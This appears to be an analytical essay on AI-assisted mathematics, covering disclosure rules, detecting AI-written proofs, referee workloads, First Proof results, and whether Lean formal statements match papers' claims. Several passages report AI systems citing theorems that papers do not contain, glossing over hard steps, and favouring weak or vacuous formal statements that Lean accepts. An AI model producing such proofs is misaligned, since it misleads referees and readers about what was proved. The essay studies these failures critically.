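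De Bie had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated, when he wrote up the results. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, while some refused to name the model they had used. One author said that AI had noticed a link between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Noticing such a link is real mathematical help, but it adds no step to the proof that a kernel could check.

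Papers without an AI statement should become rarer. Springer has told one journal's editorial board, on which De Bie serves, that it will make these statements obligatory for new submissions by the end of the year. But compulsory statements can be uninformative. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 95 of those statements were identical.

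Kretschmer argues that disclosure should be detailed and mandatory. He thinks being forthright in scientific writing is always responsible, so authors in doubt should give more detail than they strictly need to. He considers this urgent because of his experience reviewing for the SODA conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were low-quality and AI-heavy. Half of those were bad enough to reject without sending to other reviewers, but the rest were harder to spot. One received positive scores from experts who had read the polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance.

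This is good evidence that reviewers need help, but weaker evidence that disclosure would provide it, since people who submit papers they have not read seem unlikely to be candid about how they made them. Kretschmer does not claim that disclosure would solve everything. Details from honest authors would still be useful. De Bie recommends that they state which models they used, for which sections or lemmas, and whether they used them to explore, prove or review. Huiberts goes further in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities* and would require a full methods section that includes the hints people gave the model, how often it found the key ideas, what it cost and the raw transcripts.

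### Disclosure as a trigger

In these proposals, the purpose of disclosure is to inform readers. If a journal required a machine-checked proof whenever authors disclosed substantial AI use, disclosing it would create a lot of extra work for them.

Suppose c is the burden of formalizing a paper, p is the chance that the journal discovers undisclosed AI use, and S is the harm the penalty would do to the author, measured on the same scale as c. An author who considers only these factors will disclose if c is less than p × S. When p is close to zero, such an author will disclose only if formalization is very easy or the penalty is enormous. Many authors would disclose anyway because they think it is right, and they would do the extra work while others avoided it. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, makes this complaint about ordinary disclosure rules, under which a dishonest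 author can leave the box unchecked. If disclosure also triggered a formalization requirement, the papers that escaped checking would probably include many of those that most needed it.

Authors already have reasons not to disclose their use of AI. According to an article from Washington University in St. Louis, disclosure brings almost no benefit and risks a sceptical referee or a reader who takes "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". The article expresses the hope that these risks will disappear once everyone discloses and the statement becomes as routine as a software citation. The effort of formalizing a proof would not disappear in that way, because it does not depend on what other authors do.

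Authors may also have the most reason to hide AI use where a requirement would matter most. The only experimental evidence here concerns AI reviewers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for disclosing AI assistance, but all the AI reviewers penalized a statement that AI had done all the work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues, without data, that authors in philosophy have the strongest incentive to underreport AI use in career-defining work. The same could easily be true in mathematics, although a famous theorem also attracts the most readers.

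*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) concludes that voluntary disclosure will not lead to a workable standard. It recommends that researchers disclose AI use at each stage of their work, and argues that those who are open about it and produce strong research should not be penalized. A journal would struggle to follow this advice while also requiring formalization of papers that disclose AI use.

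### Detecting AI-written mathematics

The incentive to disclose would be stronger if editors could detect AI-written proofs. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested this in *SnapJudge*, using papers posted to arXiv between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They removed a proof or a paragraph of prose and had one of 15 language models write the missing passage, given the rest of the paper. They checked whether detectors could tell the replacement from the original.

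When researchers tested Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, on text extracted from PDFs, it labelled only 32% of the proofs by frontier models as AI-written. The share rose to 66% after they reset its threshold to allow one false alarm per thousand human-written passages. The researchers' own detector, SnapJudge, which analyses an image of the page, identified 92% at the same false-alarm rate. So AI-written mathematics is detectable, at least when nobody rewrites the model's text.

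The false-alarm rate applies to each passage, and a paper can contain many. If a human-written paper has 20 proofs and the errors are independent, a rate of one in a thousand gives about a 2% chance of flagging at least one proof. That is too high for an automatic penalty. A rate of one in ten thousand lowers the chance to about 0.2%, and SnapJudge still caught more than 82% of AI-written passages at that setting.

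Authors can also make detection harder by having a model imitate a particular author's style. When Epoch AI tested three slightly older detectors on scientific text written this way, between 24% and 29% of it passed as human, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Detectors can also mistake human writing for AI-generated text after an AI system has polished it. Even at a very strict setting, the detectors that Huang and colleagues built flagged between 17% and 42% of AI-polished human peer reviews. A later version with a separate category for polished text almost never made this mistake in tests, but it missed about a fifth of the AI-generated proofs.

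A deeper limitation is that these detectors respond to how a passage is written. Huang and colleagues found that their detectors flagged correct AI-written proofs nearly as often as incorrect ones, and did not flag incorrect human proofs. A detector may therefore miss a proof that came entirely from a language model if the author rewrote it. Huang and colleagues flagged 17.6% of the proofs they sampled from mathematics papers posted in August 2026, about half the share of papers in De Bie's study whose authors reported mathematical use a few weeks later. The samples and units differ, but the gap is consistent with much of the help leaving no trace in the text. A detector might give an editor reason to ask questions, but it cannot establish who found the proof.

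### Whether AI-assisted papers should face a higher bar

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, argues that correctness should be judged by the same standard with or without AI. He wants authors to disclose what their tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof. But he thinks hidden use cannot be reliably inferred from prose style, so he would evaluate every paper against the same baseline of what AI tools can do. A single standard for correctness is appealing because whether a theorem is true does not depend on who or what proved it.

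Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that mathematicians who report results from language models have special duties to write explanations that people can follow, supply a formalization, and publish the prompts, the exact model and any software that guided it. He accepts that a formal statement may not match the paper and that AI systems have found bugs in proof checkers. Still, he thinks a formalized proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, novel informal argument, and easier to check. He does not demand that the formalization meet Mathlib's conventions, because that takes specialized knowledge.

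Boldt argues that it is fair to hold these authors to a higher "burden of proof" because a language model has spared them much of the usual effort. He also wants to protect referees from a flood of quickly produced papers. Huiberts agrees that such papers require different and less work from their authors and bring extra responsibilities, but asks for better reporting of methods, not formalization.

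How little work a proof took is a poor reason to demand more evidence that the theorem is true. Nobody asks for extra checking when a mathematician finds a proof in an afternoon, and Craven's mathematician saved half her time without making her proof less reliable. Boldt's argument about referees is better. The effort of writing a paper used to limit how many people submitted, and a formalization requirement could restore some of that limit. But it would be a strange way to limit submissions, because formalization takes less effort as AI systems get better at it, and a cap would be simpler.

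His strongest reason comes earlier in the essay, where he argues that language models produce text that resembles a proof but often contains subtle mistakes. If AI-written proofs are more likely to be wrong in ways that readers miss, a journal can hold every paper to the same standard of correctness and still ask for more evidence for some. Guo could probably accept this, since he recommends repeated, independent checking of AI output. But this reason supports extra checks only for papers with AI-written arguments, and editors have trouble identifying those papers.

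### A trigger that ignores AI

A journal could avoid the problem by requiring at least one named author to sign a statement that they had checked the whole proof and could explain it. If nobody could sign, the journal would ask for a machine-checked proof. AGMAI describes the norm behind this requirement as one of the most important in mathematics: authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI systems have made it easy to produce a paper that breaks this norm.

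Craven's mathematician could sign for her written proof, though the journal would need a policy on her program. Idrissi, who asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising AI argument and then reads it critically himself, could also sign. Nobody could sign for an AI-written manuscript that no one had read. The rule would also have covered Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which had much the same problem without any language model. Joint papers would need some flexibility, because an analyst and an algebraist may each understand only their own half. The journal could let them sign for separate sections as long as someone vouched for each step.

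Authors could lie about this too, and a signature might become as routine as the statement in those 95 ICLR submissions. But an editor can test the claim by asking the author to explain a step the referee chose, whereas editors have no comparable test for whether someone used AI. An author could still use AI to prepare, and questioning authors takes time, so editors would probably do it only when suspicious.

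The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. However, they do not regard detection as a long-term solution and would prefer venues to establish that authors stand behind a paper before sending it out for review.

A signature shows that someone accepts responsibility for a proof, but it doesn't show that the proof is correct. A trigger based on signatures seems much better than one based on AI use if the main worry is papers that nobody has read. It offers little reassurance if the worry is that AI-written proofs contain mistakes too subtle for human readers, since an honest author may read the proof carefully and still miss them.

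## How much referees can check

If an honest author can read an AI-written proof carefully and still miss a mistake, so can a referee, who usually spends much less time on it. Nobody seems to have measured what share of wrong proofs referees catch. The available evidence consists of interviews with editors, a few counts of errors in published papers, and recent tests in which experts graded AI-written proofs.

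### What referees do with a proof

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about 100 referees' technical reports. The interviewees said refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. Some papers took far longer, and one interviewee remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness because they think a second would waste scarce effort.

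Referees rarely read a paper line by line. They look for the structure of the argument, find the steps where the difficulty must lie, and read those closely. One interviewee opens a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from past attempts at the problem that the crucial step has to be there. Referees read the parts that look plausible less closely. Another interviewee found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and simply believed the rest.

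Referees also check papers by well-known mathematicians less carefully, at least in those mathematicians' own fields. This shortcut works badly for AI-assisted papers, because a mathematician's record of careful proofs is weak evidence that a language model's proof is correct.

According to the interviewees, referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often, a referee cannot follow a step and asks the author to explain it. The author usually can, but sometimes the referee remains unconvinced and still cannot point to an error. One editor who could not get anyone to comment on a paper learned at a party that this was because experts doubted the result but had not found the mistake.

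Such disagreements can last for years. Fukui recounts the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in 2018, and Mochizuki rejected their criticism. A journal published the papers in 2021, but mathematicians have generally not accepted the proof, so refereeing evidently did not settle the dispute. A machine-checked proof of the right formal statement would settle a dispute like this.

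*Desperately seeking mathematical truth* (Nathanson, 2008) is harsher: "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." Nathanson means that the referee reads the introduction and the statements of the results, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if everything seems fine. This is one mathematician's impression, but several of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said much the same about lower-level journals. In a 2010 survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

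The process is also slow. Greiffenhagen cites a finding that mathematics papers take more than a year on average to get from arXiv to a journal, while physics papers take less than half a year. Editors were complaining of too many papers and too few referees before AI systems could write research papers. In a companion article, *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), one editor estimates that a journal that once rejected 70% of submissions now rejects 90%. Comparable figures for mathematics journals over the past year are hard to find, but arXiv's record month in March 2026 and the 50% jump in submissions at SODA suggest that the pressure has grown.

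### How many published papers are wrong

Joseph Grcar studied how often mathematicians publish corrections. The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes his conclusion that correction rates are low, even though mathematicians probably make errors as often as other researchers. He inferred the comparison with other researchers from general considerations about how research works, so it does not provide an error rate.

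The computer scientist Leslie Lamport tried to estimate how often published mathematics papers contain errors. He used 84 reviews written for *Mathematical Reviews* by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who read the papers unusually carefully. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) judged from these reviews that 28 of the papers contained a serious error, and that 11 of those had an incorrect result. The sample is small and covers one field, and Lamport had to judge which errors were serious. Still, it suggests that referees miss many faulty proofs, though most of the theorems are probably true.

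Eight of the first 51 reviews reported incorrect results. Two of those results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors.

Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to scan more than 65,000 arXiv papers. The system flagged errors in 3.6% of the papers sampled in geometric topology and 11.4% of those in dynamical systems. These rates are well below Lamport's, but they are weak evidence of how well referees catch errors. The system may have missed errors or flagged ones that weren't there, and the papers may not have been refereed.

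### First Proof's tests of AI-written proofs

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, offers the best evidence on how often AI-written proofs are wrong. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) posted the first batch of ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody formally graded the results. According to Scientific American, several submissions seemed to come from dialogues with a model that lasted a week and were checked by mathematicians.

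The February batch therefore gives no usable error rate, but it does show how hard checking can be. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, even though they already had correct proofs of their own. OpenAI at first considered one of its own attempts likely to be correct, but changed its mind after experts criticized the proof, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

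The organizers ran the June batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times and combines or checks its answers. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

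Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions, with at least two referees per solution, without knowing which system had produced each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems.

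A third batch followed in October, with five systems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that the two returning systems each solved two more problems than in June. The scores for the other three systems come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the list of models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

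| System | Main underlying model in October | Correct in June | Correct in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra | Not entered | 4 of 10 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not entered | 3 of 10, with 5 left blank |
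| Humanize, an open-weight system | Kimi K3 | Not entered | 0 of 10 |

An editor who knows only that a paper was AI-assisted knows little about how likely its proof is to be correct, because the system used could be nearly always right on such problems or always wrong.

In June, referees repeatedly found that AI systems proved routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers for results the papers did not contain. On a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, which it attributed to an earlier paper. All three referees noticed that the paper contained no such theorem.

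The way referees work helps them notice this pattern, because they concentrate on the hard steps and become suspicious when the level of detail suddenly drops, though all the routine detail takes time to read. The invented citations are more worrying, because a referee who has only a day for a paper may accept that a known theorem says what the author claims, especially when it sounds plausible.

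First Proof's referees had better conditions than a journal's. They worked in pairs or threes, had short papers on problems with known answers, and knew that an AI system had written every solution. Even so, they had no independent way to detect errors they had all missed, so a wrong solution that fooled every referee would count as correct. The results show how often experts find AI-written proofs wrong, but not how often one busy referee would catch the same errors in a paper by a respected colleague.

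### OpenAI's proofs of August and October

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results in Lean. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters, from a review project they were involved in. Later scrutiny has not confirmed any error that these assessments reported in a main result.

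This is a good record, but ten results that a company chose to announce are weak evidence about the average AI-written paper. The assessments also vary in depth, and three chapters have only one assessment each. Sienicki and Sienicki judged how well this record supports the proofs but did not rework the proofs.

The reviewers disagreed most about Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One recommended minor revisions, and the other recommended major revisions because several passages of analysis were too compressed to verify. The second reviewer had no counterexample. If the formal statement in the Lean proof correctly expresses the theorem, then the theorem is true and only the written argument remains in doubt.

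Reviewers can also report errors that do not exist. An early assessment of Chapter 6 included an objection to a formula that was missing a bar over a symbol, because software had dropped the bar while extracting text from the PDF. Without the bar, the probability of failure became the probability of success. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original page.

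OpenAI's October release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. There was a complete Lean proof in 42% of cases, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 Lean-verified papers, only 22% of the manuscripts. The two figures are roughly consistent if the 42% refers to problems, since 42% of 372 is 156. If so, more than three-quarters of the manuscripts had no machine-checked proof.

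By 10 October, four days after the release, 14 proofs had needed repairs, besides the three that OpenAI withdrew over the sign error. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics. Seventeen cases would be about 2% of the manuscripts, but this is a minimum, because few people could have read many of them by then. The sign error is more instructive than the percentage, because a wrong sign is easy to overlook in a step that seems routine, and this one spread to other manuscripts, much as errors did in Lamport's sample.

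Refereeing all 722 manuscripts at eight to ten hours each would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. Mathematicians as a profession could manage that once, but finding qualified referees would be difficult. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can read all the details. An AI company could produce another batch this size long before the experts had finished, since Leech and colleagues report that each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

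None of this obliges anyone to read the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton point out that putting files in a public repository is different from submitting them to a journal, and they say that whoever produced a result must show that it matters. Referees would face the full load only if people submitted many such papers.

### An illustrative calculation

The effect on journals depends on how many submitted papers are wrong and how many of the wrong ones referees catch. Nobody knows either number, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, 30 of them wrong, and its referees catch 21 of the wrong ones (70%) and accept all the correct ones. The journal then publishes 79 papers, of which nine, or about 11%, are wrong.

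Now suppose the journal also receives 100 AI-written papers, 60 of them wrong, and the extra work means that referees catch only 50% of wrong papers, whether or not AI wrote them. Of the 90 wrong papers in total, 45 get through. The journal publishes 155 papers, and 29% of them are wrong.

| Papers submitted | Share of wrong papers caught | Wrong papers among those published |
| --- | --- | --- |
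| 100 human papers, 30 wrong | 70% | 9 of 79 (11%) |
| The same, plus 100 AI papers, 60 wrong | 50% | 45 of 155 (29%) |
| The same, plus 100 AI papers, 60 wrong | 70% | 27 of 137 (20%) |
| The same, plus 100 AI papers, 10 wrong | 50% | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| The same, plus 100 AI papers, 60 wrong, with machine-checked proofs required for AI papers | 70% for human papers, 100% for AI papers | 9 of 119 (8%) |

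If referees still catch the same fraction of wrong papers, the share of published papers that are wrong still rises to 20%, because more of the submissions are wrong. If only 10% of the AI papers are wrong, which was ProofCouncil's failure rate in October, the share stays at 11% even with overworked referees. The journal would still publish 20 wrong papers instead of nine, and later authors could build on any of them.

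The last row shows the best case for a formalization requirement. It assumes that every correct AI paper gets a machine-checked proof and that every formal statement matches its paper. Under those assumptions, the requirement keeps out all 60 wrong AI papers. The nine wrong papers that remain are by humans, and a rule limited to AI would not cover them.

### Why referees might cope

Refereeing works well when a result matters enough. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent the summer on the manuscript and emailed Wiles frequent questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed while attending Wiles's lectures on the proof. Wiles and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair it.

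Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed believe that mathematicians eventually find the mistakes in important papers, usually when someone tries to use the result. An error in a paper that nobody uses may go unnoticed, but it does less harm. This is a reasonable defence of the current system for papers by humans.

The Katz example is less convincing for AI-written papers, because few of them will get a summer of an expert's attention. Katz could also question an author who understood the proof. If nobody understands an AI-written proof, a referee who gets stuck has no such author to ask. The model might produce an explanation, but the referee would have to check that as well.

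Newer models may solve part of the problem by making fewer errors. OpenAI's model solved five of ten problems correctly in June and seven of ten in October, while the cost per batch fell from $117 to $36. However, *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. In October, a wrong solution could earn a negative score and a blank one scored zero, which rewarded systems for leaving a problem blank when they had no proof. Journals would benefit if authors' tools also returned nothing in such cases. But authors can choose any model, and every solution from the open-weight system tested in October contained major errors.

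AI systems could also help referee papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, tested 11 models as reviewers of 200 papers with 717 known issues. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found 77% of the issues but found every issue in only 46% of the papers. Even together, the models missed 10% of the issues.

If an AI reviewer caught 77% of the wrong papers that human referees missed, the number of wrong papers in the example would fall from 45 to about ten. That estimate is optimistic, because human and AI reviewers probably overlook some of the same errors, and finding 77% of issues is different from catching 77% of wrong papers.

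Other tests are less encouraging. *QEDBench* (2026) found that AI judges graded university-level proofs more generously than human experts did, though it tested models that are now about a year old. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to score the severity of errors in 17 flawed proofs and 13 that reviewers had called correct. In pairs of one flawed and one correct proof, it rated the flawed one as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help an editor decide which papers need a closer look, but it is far from enough to certify a proof as correct. Some journals would also have to change their rules to allow such checks. The LMS, for example, currently treats uploading a manuscript for AI review as misconduct.

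Finally, journals can turn papers away without checking them. Many top journals first ask a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on whether a paper would be important if it were correct. One editor told Greiffenhagen that this should take one to five minutes. Journals adopted the practice because submissions had outgrown the supply of experts. Most of the papers they reject are correct but not interesting enough. The same filter would remove many competent AI-written papers on minor problems.

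A quick opinion would not screen out an exciting false theorem, because the person giving it assumes that the proof is right. At some journals, a paper with a favourable quick opinion has an 80–90% chance of acceptance, so the technical referee is the remaining protection. Papers judged not interesting enough can also go to less selective journals, where several editors thought the checking was weakest.

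A referee can also decline to search for an error and ask the author to formalize the proof. Fukui submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer replied that such proofs almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to look for it. The reviewer suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI agents. Fukui spent months doing so and found that the whole proof depended on a claim the manuscript had never proved.

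The reviewer saved experts a lot of time without any formal rule. But the reviewer had reason to be suspicious, because the problem was famous and had a history of failed proofs. A reviewer would not have that reason to suspect a polished AI-written paper on an obscure problem.

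## Does the formal statement say what the paper claims?

A referee who asks for a Lean proof, as Fukui's reviewer did, no longer has to search a long argument for a subtle mistake. But someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they express the theorem in the paper. The argument for requiring machine-checked proofs assumes that someone can do this.

A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because the paper is not part of its input. An author could write a second formal statement of what the paper is meant to claim, and a program could compare the two, but a reader would still have to check the second statement against the paper's ordinary language.

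Fukui calls the choice of the formal statement "the real review" now that kernels can check proofs. This review may be manageable. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay from Stanford's computer science department, argues that someone who relies on a checked proof needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which together are much shorter than the proof. How much shorter depends on the theorem, and even a one-line statement can be wrong.

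### Slips in two famous statements

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With the variables renamed, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. Setting x = y = z = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because a false statement can be meaningful. The author should have added the condition that x, y and z are positive.

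Lean would not accept a proof of this version, so the mistake would not put a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a journal, but a disproof would be easy. If someone stated an open conjecture this carelessly and asked an AI system to prove or refute it, the system could return a machine-checked refutation that had no bearing on the real conjecture.

Mathlib once had a statement with this kind of weakness. The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) has a value for every complex number s except 1, where it goes to infinity. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. But a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib also assigns one to ζ(1), which has no mathematical significance, like Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0.

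Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a "somewhat embarrassing episode" in which Mathlib's early wording of the Riemann Hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. If Lean's value for ζ(1) had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The value is about −0.98, so the early wording was right by luck. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit such a mistake. The current wording, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, includes the condition `s ≠ 1`.

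Authors can write a formal statement that is correct only by luck and not notice. The American Institute of Mathematics has published open problems from a workshop as Lean statements with blank proofs. One asserts that every zero of ζ is simple, meaning that the derivative is not zero there. The statement does not exclude s = 1, where ζ is undefined, and this is harmless only because Lean assigns ζ(1) a nonzero value.

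These are short statements about famous problems, and experts found the flaws. A new theorem in an ordinary paper will have far fewer readers.

### Mistakes that survive a successful proof

Both of these slips could have made a statement false. Under a formalization requirement, journals would mostly avoid such mistakes, because authors would submit only statements that Lean had accepted with a proof, and those statements are true if the kernel works. The mistakes that would remain are the ones that make a theorem easier to prove.

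Checking that the formal statement matches the paper's claim matters more when an AI system writes the statement. A system that keeps revising its work until Lean accepts it will be unable to prove a statement that is accidentally false, but will quickly prove one that is accidentally too weak. The process therefore favours weak statements even if nobody intends to cheat.

| Failure | Example | Would a successful proof rule it out? |
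| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement is wrong | Fermat's Last Theorem with 0 allowed | Only if the mistake makes the statement false |
| A definition is wrong | `IsEven` meaning "divisible by three" | Only if the mistake makes the statement false |
| The statement has an extra hypothesis | "Every prime number equal to 4 is odd" | No |
| The proof is of a lesser result | A corollary in place of the main theorem | No |

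The example about primes comes from the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The intended claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd. The faulty version assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. Lean accepts this theorem, but it is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because no number satisfies both conditions.

That example is easy to spot, but other impossible hypotheses can be harder to notice. Several conditions may each look reasonable, and it may take a proof to show that they conflict. An author can also declare a hypothesis earlier in the file, far from the theorem it affects. Checking the list of axioms won't reveal the problem, because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement, not an axiom.

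A formal theorem can also depend on a hypothesis that may be true but has not been proved. The lecture notes describe a formalization in which some corollaries assume a condition that the project does not prove. The project labels these corollaries as conditional. Without that label, a reader could easily mistake them for finished results.

### Lean code for something other than the main theorem

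The best count of a fidelity failure so far concerns OpenAI's October release. Buzzard reports that 290 of its theorems come with Lean code, and that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. (The 290 includes partial formalizations, which may be why it is well above DeMillo and Lipton's count of 162 Lean-verified papers.)

One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture in full generality. The conjecture, open since 1960, is that a number called the multiplicity cannot fall when one passes from a local ring to a larger ring that is flat over it. But the main theorem in the paper's Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in its own right. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the Lean code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also falls short of that paper's main result.

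OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard has the impression that the company published while some formalizations were incomplete. The 38 cases are therefore weak evidence that AI systems misunderstand theorems, but good evidence that an editor learns very little from knowing that a paper comes with Lean code. All 38 papers would satisfy a carelessly worded requirement. A better rule would make authors identify the results they had formalized, so that an editor could at least check that the main theorem was among them.

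The count also doesn't show whether the other 252 or so formal statements are right. Buzzard has no reason to expect them to fail a careful check, but notes that nobody has yet checked them systematically.

An editor would most like to know how often AI systems mistranslate theorems from research papers, but a measured rate is hard to find. The lecture notes mention many evaluation papers and a benchmark, ProofNet, that tests whether translations are faithful. But ProofNet consists of textbook exercises, and Mathlib already has most of the definitions they need. A good score on it would not show that a system can state a theorem about objects that a research paper introduces.

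AI developers have also translated problems in bulk for training. According to the same notes, Google DeepMind formalized about a million competition problems for AlphaProof, and Goedel-Prover's developers formalized 1.64 million statements. Developers can tolerate some bad translations in training data, but at a journal each one would result in a certificate for the wrong theorem.

### Where Mathlib runs out of definitions

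When Mathlib contains every concept in a theorem, the formal statement may be only a few lines long. A reader can concentrate on those lines and rely on the experts who reviewed the library's definitions.

Mathlib covers some fields much more fully than others. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas for results about numerical methods, such as how rounding errors build up in a calculation. They found 13, all in two files. An author in that field would have to define many basic concepts before stating a theorem, and a referee would have to read those definitions.

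The Hodge conjecture shows how large this job can get. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems and concerns which features of a geometric shape come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version that takes more than 10,000 lines of code just to state the conjecture, on top of Mathlib, which still lacks some of the necessary concepts.

A completed proof can need almost as much reading. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry (the 24 rotations of a cube form one), and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (26 October 2026) that its staff, directing dozens of AI agents, had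 formalized the proof in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The theorem itself takes up five lines of Tau Ceti, a Lean library that AI systems write from plans that people control. The file containing them imports more than 250,000 other lines of Tau Ceti code. Buzzard judges that about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. A reader has to understand only about one line in every 7,700 of the whole formalization, as one would expect from the Stanford essay. But 5,600 lines of technical definitions are still a lot to read, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

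### Testing definitions by what they prove

Buzzard says the strongest evidence that Axiom formalized the right statement is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list. If a wrong definition had replaced one sporadic group with another group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, and Lean should have rejected every attempt to prove it.

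A proof gives much less protection against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list matched every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. That seems very unlikely here, since a trivial theorem shouldn't need 43 million lines of proof, but a definition could still include some groups it shouldn't. To rule that out, someone has to prove other facts about the definitions, for example that each group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements.

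Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, does this for separately built versions of 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. If someone proved in Lean that Höhn's groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, a mistake in the definitions would escape notice only if it appeared in both sets.

Höhn's work also shows why choosing the tests takes expertise. Two of the infinite families, the orthogonal and symplectic groups, contain different groups with the same number of elements. A definition that confused them would pass tests of size and simplicity. Höhn tells them apart by counting classes of involutions, which are elements that cancel out when applied twice. Someone who did not know group theory would probably not think of this test.

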